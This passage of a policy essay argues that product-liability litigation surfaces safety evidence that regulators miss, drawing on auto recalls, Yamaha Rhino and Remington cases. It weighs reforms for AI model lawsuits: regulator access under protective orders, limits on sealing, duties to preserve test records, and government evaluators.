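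The Center for Justice & Democracy's *Litigation’s Safety Role; Auto Recalls and Beyond* (2019) summarises his results. Recalls that followed litigation were on average four times larger than others and more often concerned parts critical to occupant safety. The vast majority involved more dangerous defects. In the six cases, lawyers uncovered defects whose existence or extent had been unknown to manufacturers, regulators and the public. They hired experts, examined parts, obtained documents and questioned employees, and their fees gave them a reason to keep looking.

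The comparison does not show that the lawsuits caused the larger recalls, because a defect that injures many people both leads to lawsuits and makes a large recall more likely. The case studies are better evidence of a causal link because they trace how particular defects came to light. But the six cases were chosen because lawsuits came first, so they cannot show how often regulators need lawsuits to find defects. The summary also comes from a group that campaigns to protect the right to sue.

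A less formal example suggests that regulators sometimes miss a pattern that is visible in court records. Starting in 2005, the Consumer Product Safety Commission received reports of deaths and injuries when Yamaha Rhino off-road vehicles tipped over, but it saw no clear pattern and took no action. In 2007 a Rhino flipped and killed ten-year-old Ellie Sand. Lincoln Daily News' *How secrecy in U.S. courts hobbles regulators* describes how her father, a house painter, used a computer in a law library to find more than a dozen lawsuits over the vehicle. He needed only the complaints, which were public from the first day, and no internal documents.

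Officials could monitor AI suits in the same way. They could see a sudden rise in complaints about one model or one kind of harm as soon as people sue. These complaints are weaker evidence than a company's test results, since anyone can make an allegation, but they come years earlier.

The route from lawsuit to recall would be harder to copy for AI models because no federal agency can order their recall. R would therefore be longer even if L were the same.

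### Ways to shorten the lag

#### Letting regulators see documents under protective orders

The Meltons wanted to warn other drivers about GM's ignition switch, but a protective order of December 2011 stopped them. GM recalled the cars in 2014. Kevin Vincent, NHTSA's former chief counsel, later said the agency "could have acted sooner" if it had had the evidence.

Judges rarely refuse protective orders when both sides ask for them. Engstrom and colleagues' 2024 study of more than 2.2 million federal cases found that judges approved about 96% of joint requests, and that 392 of the 727 judges who had ruled on at least 25 of them had never turned one down. Parties might ask only when they have good reason, but of the 300 approved orders the researchers read, only 17% gave reasons specific to the case. The data end in 2014, but companies still want secrecy and plaintiffs still want documents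 quickly.

If protective orders made an exception for regulators, officials would not have to wait for publication (U), and trade secrets would not have to go on the internet. NHTSA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission have both recommended such an exception, according to Bloomberg Law, and NHTSA argues that existing law already forbids parties to block reports to safety agencies. Versions of the Sunshine in Litigation Act would have let litigants share safety evidence with regulators despite protective orders. Claims Journal reports that these bills stalled repeatedly over 30 years amid objections from business groups, which said they would make litigation costlier.

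Courts could do much of this themselves. In the 2024 study, judges signed at least 78% of joint orders without substantive changes, so the parties' template usually becomes the order. If Northern California's model order let either side send evidence of a serious danger to a public safety agency, many AI cases would probably adopt that exception. California and New York already have a channel for such evidence, since both states' laws let members of the public report critical safety incidents.

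The exception would remove the delay between the handover of a document and its publication, which was more than two years in the Melton case. It would not shorten the period before discovery, the stage at which the San Francisco court paused the ChatGPT product liability cases.

#### Limits on sealing

Engstrom and colleagues' 2026 study of more than 2 million federal cases found that judges granted at least 90% of motions to seal documents, although the strict legal standard requires specific reasons. Half of the roughly 600 orders the researchers read did not cite the standard. The high grant rate may be partly because the other side rarely objects, so a busy judge hears no argument against secrecy. Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019) found that over 20 years judges had sealed evidence relevant to public health and safety in about half of the 115 largest consolidated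 product-defect cases.

Late disclosure can do serious harm. A federal court in Montana sealed evidence that Remington had known for decades about a defect that could make its Model 700 rifle fire by itself. In 2000, one of these rifles killed nine-year-old Gus Barber 85 miles from the accident that had led to the sealed case. A judge partly unsealed the file in 2012.

A useful reform for AI cases would give a company a short deadline, perhaps 14 days, to justify sealing any safety evidence, and would unseal the evidence automatically if the company missed the deadline. Some evidence should stay secret, though, such as a test report that explains how to get past a model's safeguards or how the model helped with a weapon. A judge could keep that report from the public and still send it to officials, so for the most dangerous subjects, giving regulators access is probably more valuable than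 automatic unsealing.

#### Duties to preserve test records

A company's duty to keep evidence starts only when it expects a lawsuit, and by then it may have deleted some. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission is concerned that early signs of an incident are often scattered and easily lost before a company knows anything has gone wrong, so it wants developers to track and document them beforehand. The Commission also says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Under the Code of Practice, companies must update their incident reports and keep them for at least five years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

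The five-year retention rules in California and New York cover only the unredacted originals of documents that a company published with redactions. A broader duty would cover test plans, raw results, launch approvals and the weights of each released model, which would let evaluators rerun old tests. It would not lead to earlier lawsuits, but it could shorten discovery because the parties would have less to argue about over which records exist and who can search them.

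A five-year preservation period would be enough for most of the cases in the tables, but not for those brought by people hurt as children, who may sue a decade later. Lawmakers could set a longer period for products that minors use. Preservation costs money, and thieves could steal the old weights. Companies might also respond to the duty by testing less, so it would work better alongside a requirement to run the tests.

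#### Government evaluators

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December 2026, and none is law. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

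- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

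Evaluators inside a company could read test results before a release, so those results would reach them without any lag, and officials could learn about a risk before anyone was injured. The power to block a model would also cut R, since officials would no longer have to persuade a judge first. This reform would improve timing much more than any change to court secrecy could, and it is the only one of the four that could help before a first catastrophic harm.

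Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If it became law in January 2027, they would start around July 2028, about eight model generations later at the recent pace. The government would also have to compete with the companies it would be inspecting to hire people who understand the tests.

Evaluators see only what the company shows them, and a company under pressure to launch might withhold a worrying result. Employees who sue, or who testify in someone else's suit, could reveal this years later. Their evidence would come too late to affect decisions about that model, but it could still help officials decide whether evaluators need more access.
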